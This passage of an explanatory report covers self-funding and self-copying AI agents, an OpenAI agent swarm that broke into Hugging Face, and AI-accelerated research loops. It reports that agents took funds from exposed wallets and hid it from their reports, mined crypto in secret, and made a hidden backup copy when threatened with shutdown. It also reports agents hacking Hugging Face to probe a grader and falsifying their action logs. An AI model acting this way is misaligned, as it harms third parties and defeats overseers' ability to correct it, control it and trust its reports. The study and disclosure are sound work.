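Bankless points out that Automaton makes survival the goal, rather than completing tasks, and finds this somewhat concerning because AI models have already gone to some lengths in tests to avoid being turned off. An Automaton agent that covered its costs would reach Level 2 on Qu and colleagues' scale, since it would still depend on one host, Conway Cloud. If its copies also bought their computing there, the company could cut them all off together.

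Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, criticised the project within days. He objected to agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI", by which he meant that people would take longer to see and correct what an agent had done. He thinks Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI instead of helping it run without oversight. His concern fits the earlier example, in which delay made a growing population much harder to remove.

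Nader Dabit, who works in developer relations, replied that people in cryptocurrency have usually made progress by releasing strange things before anyone understood why they mattered. This is a reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't address Buterin's worry about where it leads. Bankless sympathises with both and suggests trying such agents in controlled settings first. It is late to do that with Automaton, because Conway cannot recall a template that people have already downloaded.

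When Automaton appeared, nobody had verified that Conway Cloud could work at a meaningful scale. Two months later, Qu and colleagues still had doubts about how much agents could earn.

### iLands and its emails

iLands, which launched in July 2026, is easier to assess because so many people heard from its agents. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, explains that people create agents on the platform and iLands gives the agents what they need to work on the internet unsupervised. The agents offer small jobs to strangers and can spend their earnings on tokens, which here means units of AI computing and has nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

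By September, the agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics around the world. One offered to check the facts in an article for $20. Others asked for payment to describe what street-view maps showed, report what they saw on exposed surveillance cameras, or explain what an AI agent is. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, reports in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he got more than a dozen such messages in three days. The first corrected a poem on his website's error page, and most offered to do his research for about $25.

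Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who writes about whether AI systems could be conscious, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or paid work. Some of the agents wrote that they needed tokens to continue existing.

The agents' emails suggest that business was poor. Koebler reports that many of them were about failing to make money. One agent offered journalists a story under the heading "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying", though a sales pitch is weak evidence about the market.

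According to figures the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, gave in September, an average agent used 230 credits a day, or $0.23 at $1 per 1,000 credits. For about 27,000 agents, that is roughly $6,200 a day. Only 173 of them were dormant.

iLands was covering much of the cost of running the agents, so the small number of dormant agents doesn't show that the rest were earning enough to support themselves. At these prices, the whole population costs about $2.3 million a year to run, and a well-funded start-up could cover that for some time even if the agents sold nothing. The number of agents still running is therefore better evidence of the company's budget than of the agents' earnings. A better measure would be the share of agents that had run for several months on customers' money alone.

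The low cost makes self-funding look more achievable. One $25 job would pay for an agent for about 109 days. At five emails a day, the agent would need only one buyer for every 540 or so emails. But if each recipient spent ten seconds on an email, those 540 emails would take up an hour and a half of other people's time. Because the agent doesn't pay recipients for that time, sending the emails can be profitable for it even when they do more harm than good overall.

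### An experiment with scarce energy

On iLands, the effects of the agents' instructions are hard to separate from those of the subsidy and the choices of the agents' creators. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) controlled these conditions in 24 small simulated worlds. Each world lasted up to 25 days and contained six identical agents running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model.

Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It lost 3 units a day, plus 0.08 units each time it called the AI model, and was out of the simulation if its energy reached zero. Three cybersecurity puzzles were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checked the answers. The agents could send messages, give each other energy and vote for a leader, but nobody told them to trade, cooperate or compete.

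The 12 worlds in the main comparison give enough figures to work out how well the agents supported themselves:

| Quantity | Units of energy |
|---|---|
| Daily charges (791 agent-days at 3 units) | 2,373 |
| Model calls (18,349 at 0.08 units) | 1,468 |
| Total cost | 3,841 |
| Earned from 62 solved puzzles | 944 |

The agents earned about a quarter of the energy they used. At their average rate of use, the starting energy alone would have lasted nearly eight days. They survived for 11 days on average, so working added about three days.

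The three daily puzzles were worth 70 units, more than twice the 29 or so that six agents typically used in a day, but the agents solved few of the harder ones. Given the total of 944 units, at least 54 of the 62 solved puzzles must have been the easiest kind. The results show that agents can run out of money while well-paid work goes undone because it is too hard for them. They don't predict what agents would earn in a real market, because Zhang and Shang chose the prices and rewards.

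The agents in those 12 worlds also helped each other, making 86 transfers of energy. Of the 34 transfers to agents that couldn't pay their next daily charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to pay. Some transfers were loans that the recipient repaid. Sharing can get an agent through a temporary shortage, but it adds no energy to the group, so it couldn't make up for three-quarters of the cost.

In half of the 12 worlds, the elected leader decided who worked on which puzzle. In the other half, the agents held the same elections but the system assigned the work at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two scores, one for access to work and one for energy, each running from 0 (everyone equal) towards 1 (one agent has everything). Inequality was 0.085 higher where the leader assigned the work, a result that only just met the statistical threshold they had set in advance. Leaders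 gave themselves more of the work, but their worlds also had fewer days when no work was assigned.

This matters for copying because only agents with a surplus can pay for copies. A group that loses money on average could still contain a few agents rich enough to copy themselves. In these worlds, however, part of the richer agents' advantage came from holding office, which a copy would not inherit.

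### What caused the emails

Tang apologised to Sebo for the emails and said that iLands had found no platform instruction or human direction behind them. He may well be right, but the experiment suggests that agents can behave this way without being told to.

Zhang and Shang removed the sentence telling agents to survive from four worlds and left the energy rules in place. The agents still gave energy to others that were about to run out, at about the same rate. In another four worlds, the sentence stayed but running out of energy had no effect. Agents there made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. Four worlds per condition is a small sample, but the drop is large. The energy rules seem to have mattered much more than the instruction to survive.

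Agents in the worlds without real energy costs still competed for work. They contested 89 elections and promised access to puzzles 36 times in exchange for support or other favours. So if iLands gave its agents unlimited free computing, they might stop writing about their need for tokens but continue to look for jobs.

Several features of iLands made mass emailing likely. The agents had credits that could run out, work to sell, and a way to email anyone. An extra email cost them very little, and nothing stopped an agent from writing to someone dozens of others had already contacted. Even if each agent sent Sebo only one polite message, he would still have received 40. Similar models given similar aims also tend to choose the same targets, and a philosopher who studies AI consciousness is an obvious person for an AI agent to email. Lopez-Lira warned of a similar problem in trading, where similar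 agents might all sell at once.

iLands responded by adding an unsubscribe link. Tang said it was also considering limits on how many emails agents could send, and checks to stop several agents from contacting the same person. These changes would slow the emails without shutting down any agents. Outsiders could do the same, since Tedium reports that all of Smith's messages came from a single iLands domain, which an email provider could block. The agents are also likely to face a balancing loop of their own, because people who receive many such offers will stop reading them.

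### Agents that took what they lacked

An agent can also run short of money when nobody has made it responsible for its own costs. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes an incident on 26 June, during internal training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had to update a trading program and deploy it on an Ethereum test network, where the coins have no market value. Deploying it required a small fee, but OpenAI had supplied no funds and had not given the model permission to spend anyone else's.

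The model searched for accounts whose recovery phrases were public, found 362, and paid the fee from one that had enough in it. It reasoned that the coins were abandoned and worthless, and it didn't mention in its report that it had used somebody else's account. It needed the money only to finish its task, not to keep running, so an agent can have a reason to take funds even when its survival is not at stake.

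Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that researchers found an agent they were training had secretly begun to mine cryptocurrency. They tightened its restrictions and changed the training. Unlike an ordinary miner, an agent that mines on its developer's machines pays nothing for power, so any coins it gets are profit to whoever controls the wallet.

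Neither agent was self-funding, since that requires income from customers. However, stolen money would count the same as earned money in the growth formula, and stolen computing would lower the running cost to zero. Theft might therefore let a population of agents grow when honest work would not. It would also give victims and the police a reason to look for the agents, which should raise the takedown rate.

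### The agent whose owner had "died"

In November 2026 a developer who goes by the name Vechen claimed that an agent had earned money and copied itself. He put Google's Gemini 4 Neon in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, with a note saying its owner had died. He gave the agent no task. EconoTimes' *Gemini 4 Neon Made Server Copies in Two Tests, Developer Says* (2026) reports that nobody has independently reproduced the test. Vechen has not published a full account of it.

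According to him, the agent found an empty account, a payment card that did not work, an AI subscription with ten days left and a server that would close in 29 days. It scheduled itself to wake every 30 minutes and duplicated its setup on two servers. It then opened a cryptocurrency wallet, created more than 40 sub-agents and entered programming contests. It won its first prize thirty hours after the note.

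Soha's *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví tiền*, a Vietnamese report, says that two contests paid about $3 each and that the agent ended up with about $5.52. That might pay for a month of the cheapest kind of rented server, but almost certainly not for running more than 40 sub-agents on a leading AI model for over a day, a bill the agent never had to pay. Contest prizes are also limited, so 100 copies of the agent entering the same contests would mostly compete with one another.

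News reports differ on whether Vechen could stop the agent by cutting off its access. OhmyNews, a South Korean site, takes his post to mean that the agent stopped working once he did so. But it also quotes him in English as saying that he cut the agent's internet, its Google Cloud and the site where it earned money, "and none of it worked". This most naturally means that the cuts failed. Soha's account supports this reading, because it says that the agent found another route to the internet and continued for 13 hours before it was stopped. Even if the cuts failed, they were partial measures, and Vechen could presumably have shut down the virtual machine at any time.

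In a second test, on 24 and 25 November, Vechen emailed the agent from an unfamiliar address and told it to shut down and delete its work. The agent ignored the email and made a rule to reject such requests from people it could not identify. The rule is sensible, because otherwise any stranger could destroy an agent's work with one email. More worryingly, when Vechen sent another email threatening to turn off the machine himself, the agent had a working copy on another server within an hour, ready to take over if the original was inactive for two hours. According to Soha, it did not tell him about the copy.

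The copy never took over, but after an outage at a company that supplied its AI model, its monitoring program briefly displayed a message that the backup had been activated. If a backup treats an outage as a shutdown, two agents could end up running instead of one without anyone intending it.

How much of this came from the model is unclear. EconoTimes quotes Vechen as saying he never explicitly told the agent to resist shutdown or copy itself, but OhmyNews reports that the setup also included a condition that it needed nobody's permission. Vechen's software, Octopus, was built for agents that schedule their own work, change their own code and create sub-agents, and he had left the login details for an unused server beside the note. These were strong hints, but Vechen says several other models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did not carry on by themselves in the same situation.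 If that is right, the choice of model matters at least as much as the shortage of money.

The agent copied its memory, settings and passwords, but Gemini itself stayed on Google's computers. Every copy would have to keep sending requests to Google, which could refuse them all. Soha says that some of the backups stopped when there was a billing problem with Google Cloud.

### Tests of copying

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the abilities that an AI model would need to copy itself more fully, including copying the files that contain the model. Its RepliBench evaluations, published in April 2025, covered 20 groups of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest tasks.

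Models did badly at passing identity checks and setting up long-running copies. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. By the end of 2025, it reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen a model spontaneously try to replicate.

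An agent can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete the whole process. An agent that had to complete five steps in a row, with a 60% chance at each, would succeed about 8% of the time. With ten independent attempts, it would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. A real agent may not get ten attempts, because a failed one could alert the company whose servers it was using. The takedown rate therefore depends partly on whether anybody investigates failures.

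A full copy would also cost much more to run than an iLands agent. A large model needs a server with several specialised chips. At about $2 an hour per chip, a server with eight of them costs $384 a day, about as much as 1,700 iLands agents at 23 cents each. A large population could share such a server, but a single agent starting out would have to earn hundreds of dollars a day or use a much smaller model. A smaller model could probably do fewer jobs, and Zhang and Shang's agents already failed at most of the better-paid work.

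### Earning and copying at the same time

Vechen's agent comes closest to meeting both conditions, if his account is accurate, because it earned some money and made copies of itself within a few days. But the prizes did not pay for the copies, which apparently ran on servers he had already provided. There was no reinforcing loop because the agent's income did not affect how many copies it could make.

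Spore.fun linked agents' ability to copy themselves to the money they brought in, but that money came from speculators and ran out when they lost interest. Automaton's design includes the same link, but the money is meant to come from customers. No agent is yet known to have paid for a copy of itself with money from customers, let alone produced copies that did the same.

A few profitable agents would not show that this can happen. Suppose each of 27,000 agents costs $6.90 a month to run and has a 5% chance of selling one $25 job in a given month. About 1,350 would make a sale, and each would earn enough to run for more than three months, so they would look self-funding. But the average agent would earn only $1.25 that month. If the successful agents were merely lucky, their copies would do no better than average, and most would soon run out of money.

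Copies of a successful agent would do well only if they inherited the reason for its success, such as a better way of finding customers, and if enough customers remained for all of them. The agents could therefore keep multiplying only if the copies earned enough to pay for themselves and for further copies after the money from the original agent ran out. An agent that could pay only for itself might stay in business for years without multiplying.

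## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. Their incentive was a score on a cybersecurity test. They did not need to earn money, because OpenAI was paying for their computing. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Unlike in the earlier cases, where money was supposed to produce more agents, OpenAI controlled the number of agents here, but a behaviour spread among them.

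OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a separate account of what the agents wrote and did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their text.

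### The test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an AI model receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so an agent assigned one of them has to either give up or cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

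The agents rarely gave up. About 95% of those involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had spent someone else's test Ethereum in June. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to exchange messages with other agents.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. They could all download software from one internal server. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had found its task impossible left a request for help in the names of folders on that server. Other agents found the request and replied in the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

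The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and assumed that the grader would check the record of their actions and reject a calculated flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

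On 9 July the agent that had started the message board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and far more computing time left. The second agent sent out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Hugging Face seemed a promising target because it might hold records of earlier attempts at such tests, which could reveal how the grader worked.

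Early on 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential data. By about 16:00 UTC, another agent was running its own commands on the company's servers. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded private datasets and four private collections of code.

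At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, but could not identify it. The attack had already slowed considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### What the agents were looking for

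Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues emphasize the grader more. They had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. In this classification, 97 agents cited getting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 cited getting solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

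Most agents had both reasons, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. When limited to one main reason per agent, the AI model chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications closely. Still, many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution, which makes it less likely that they were mainly looking for one.

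A desire for a higher score does not explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help other agents. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they assumed that having seen the calculated flag had already disqualified them. But one agent with a very large amount of computing time left agreed to end its run early after other agents pressed it to. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate using an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to channels it had not approved.

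The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In all the records, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so.

### Whether the behaviour spread through messages

Agents had the idea of a message board more than once. The agent that started the main board did not know that another had appeared about five hours earlier. Agents had also left notes for one another on the same server in May and June. OpenAI erased those notes on 6 July, and agents were communicating again two days later. The agents ran on the same or similar models, worked on similar tasks and used the same server, so it is not surprising that several had the same idea.

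The attack, however, depended on credentials and a technique that agents had posted to the board. On 11 July, after one agent posted a working copy of the technique for extracting Hugging Face's data, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Some may have taken part only briefly. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to have found both the credentials and the technique independently on the same morning.

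Wijk and colleagues found at least three agents that seem to have independently worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, but their methods did not spread. Another agent then posted ready-to-use code, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records, mostly in small tests. All of these agents had similar abilities and reasons to cheat, so the code probably explains why falsification spread. The times of the early attempts are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them, which weakens this evidence.

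Agents could also restrain each other through messages. One agent that had gotten into an email account asked on the board whether it should write to a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the plan. Both agents were probably involved in the hacking.

The message board produced a reinforcing loop. More agents made more discoveries, which made the board more useful and gave newcomers more reason to take part. Agents also ran experiments that none could have completed alone. An agent shuts down once it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the grader works. To get around this, some agents left behind small programs that reported on the grader to the board after the agents shut down.

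This loop was limited because the agents on the board could recruit others but could not create them, unlike the copying agents in the worked example. The board attracted 53 agents in its first three hours and only 23 more in the next three. The number of agents rose sharply again on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched new batches. Once more than 90% of the agents on the board had joined the attack, the attack could grow only if more agents arrived. Interest also waned because the break-in revealed little about the grader.

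Nobody can tell from these records how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. Wijk and colleagues mostly had records of agents that had used it, so they lacked a comparison group. They couldn't test the board's effect by running the same tasks with and without a shared server, because OpenAI had locked away the main model.

They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long records, although it was one of the models that took part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The total message count is fairly reliable because it comes from searching the text for patterns, but the figure of 700 attackers and the findings about motives depend more on the model's judgement.

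### A slower loop in training

During training, a model receives a reward when it succeeds at a task. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received the reward. The reward made such break-ins more likely, and each successful one could earn another reward.

OpenAI later searched its training records and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI was rewarding correct results without always checking how a model had obtained them, which fits McConaghy's point that objectives are hard to specify.

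The loop in training helps explain why erasing the agents' notes on 6 July did not work. OpenAI says the experimental model had been training while the earlier message board was in use. After deleting the notes, OpenAI gave the same model more impossible tasks and another shared server.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to intervene, three of them before the attack:

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
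|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board, and also saw agents reach the internet without permission | Agents continued to misuse the server in June |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were using a message board during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the server, and staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
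| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

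OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, ten days after its agents broke in. During that time, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not stop the agents, and OpenAI, which could, did not know about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know which model was behind them.

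Of the four obstacles to stopping, failure to notice mattered most, but it does not fully describe what happened on 27 June. Staff had found the message board and decided it was not serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company both missed and failed to act on.

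How quickly staff acted also mattered, though less. If they had received an alert at 04:38 on 11 July, when Hugging Face's server first disclosed confidential data, and had taken as long to respond as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the agents at about 10:10. That was nearly six hours before any agent ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Many agents would already have joined the attack, but they would have done much less damage. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

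OpenAI was able to turn everything off itself, but doing so took a while. It had to end the tests, delete accounts that agents had created and shut down every running version of the experimental model. By 23 July staff thought they had shut down all the related models, but on 29 July they found another one running.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a secret key and code that the earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator control. Ending every agent involved in the original attack would not have been enough to prevent this, because what they left behind was still there for other agents to find.

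### The message board on a German wiki

OpenAI could at least erase messages from its own server. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents had traded answers on a timed test by editing an abandoned German wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes the agents as "believed to be OpenAI's". The company has acknowledged the wiki, which is the best public evidence for that attribution.

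The evidence about other websites is weaker. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to an AI agent and had it search the internet for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these sites have only a few posts, and nobody has independently confirmed much of the activity. Similar wording may suggest that similar models wrote the posts, but it doesn't show which company was running the models. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also used improvised message boards.

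OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such events. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the researchers' report on the agents, told Axios that the company should have disclosed this one immediately. A delay matters more when the messages are on somebody else's website, because the site's owner may not know what the posts are, and any agent with internet access could find and use them until someone removes them.

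### Rogue agents and self-sovereign agents

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the agents rogue because they got into Hugging Face's networks without any person's knowledge or approval. But he does not consider them self-sovereign, because their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, somebody could have found those computers and unplugged them.

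The facts mostly support him. The agents operated without human direction for days and changed tactics when something failed, so they had two of the four properties Qu and colleagues require. They did not have resource autonomy, because OpenAI paid for all the computing their models used. They took over some machines at Hugging Face and elsewhere, but used them to run commands, not the models themselves.

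Whether the agents persisted is less clear-cut. Ball points out that they did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on. But they did save their work, and agents near the end of their runs handed unfinished projects to others. A project could therefore outlast the agent that started it, as long as OpenAI kept running agents that could find the saved work.

On Qu and colleagues' scale, the agents had not got past Level 1, where a sponsor supplies the computing and can end the process. But they did far more damage than the iLands agents or Truth Terminal. The scale measures how hard an agent is to stop once people decide to stop it, and gives little indication of how much harm the agent can do before then.

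Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable and expects many to turn to crime to pay for their computing. The incident makes part of this more plausible, since agents that can steal credentials might also be able to steal computing. But these agents had little reason to leave OpenAI's computers. They were trying to get a score, which required submitting an answer inside the test, and a copy running somewhere else could not have done that. An agent trying to make money could do so from any computer with an internet connection.

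## AI developers competing to automate research

OpenAI shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it knew what they were doing. It is less clear whether OpenAI and its competitors could stop developing more capable models. Some writers think two reinforcing loops drive this work, one through money and one through research.

In the financial loop, a better model brings a company more money from customers and investors, which the company spends on computing power to train an even better model. In the research loop, a company's models write code and run experiments for its researchers, so the next model arrives sooner. Either loop could run without the other. AI companies raised money and bought computing power for years before their models helped much with research, and models could speed up research at a company whose income had stopped growing.

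Competition discourages companies from leaving either loop. A company that paused alone would give its competitors time to win over its customers and investors, so it may carry on even if its managers would prefer everyone to slow down.

### Money and computing

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that each year AI companies' revenue roughly triples and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold. A financial loop would produce growth like this, but the figures don't establish that revenue pays for the computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that outside investors finance most of these companies' spending, so the companies are not yet self-funding by the standard applied to agents earlier.

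The loop therefore depends heavily on what investors expect. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 initial public offering, the largest on record. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion that month, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The price of a memecoin also depends on expectations, but AI companies have paying customers, so they would keep much of their income if investors lost interest, though they would have to buy far less computing.

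It is also uncertain how much customers will pay for better models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Competition can limit revenue too. Bloomberg reports OpenAI's claim that its GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. If companies keep undercutting each other like this, their customers will get much of the benefit of better models.

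Revenue can't triple every year for long. A company that started with $10 billion in annual revenue would have $2.4 trillion after five years, and more than the output of the American economy after eight. The limits on computing are more immediate. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*.

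### How much AI speeds up AI research

The companies' own measures all point to a growing role for AI in research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

- Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive.
- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
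- Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these measures progress directly. More code is not necessarily better code, and a 100-fold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Becker and colleagues at METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

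METR later tried to measure Anthropic's progress from inside the company. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, reviewed computing and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

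Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real research.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration. The rest could arise because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, however quickly an AI model writes the code.

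Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence on how far AI developers have automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but it means that competition also makes the research loop harder for the public to see.

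### Whether the research loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a loop that keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing. Their test multiplies three quantities:

strength of the loop = return to research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability from better methods

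Training efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research, which compares their growth rates, is about 1. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in the formula. The loop sustains itself only if its strength is above 1, which requires each extra point to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

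Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If its strength is 0.6, about what these figures imply, and a company hires enough researchers to speed up its progress by 10%, better models then add another 6%, the improvements from those models add 3.6%, and so on, for a total of 25%. The loop multiplies the original gain by 2.5, but each round adds less than the last. Anthropic's progress could therefore have doubled because of AI, as METR reports, even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of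 AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, and adds that a loop could also pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

The finding that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training methods become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With the higher figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimated gain of 9% per point. However, they think the fourfold increase in productivity is very likely an overestimate. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, too little under either assumption.

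The latest models may also contribute more per point than the average. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those reports were accurate and research effort also doubled, the newer model would meet the 15% threshold as long as it scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But research effort usually rises by less than staff productivity, because it also depends on computing power for experiments.

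Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the total computing needed can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. They also think AI could become much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding, without improving as much at the messier work that many customers need. The research loop would then speed up without bringing in much more money.

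Their calculation leaves out the financial loop, which they expect to be slower. In their fuller model, the strengths of the two loops add together. A research loop of 0.6 and a financial loop of 0.5 would each fade out alone, but together they would exceed 1. Evidence that the research loop is too weak to sustain itself is therefore only partly reassuring while investors keep paying for more computing.

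### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger set of loops that includes governments and culture as well as companies. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over all three even if AI improves gradually and no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument starts with why these institutions serve people reasonably well today. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that the institutions need human workers. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Businesses produce what ordinary people want largely because those people earn money to spend.

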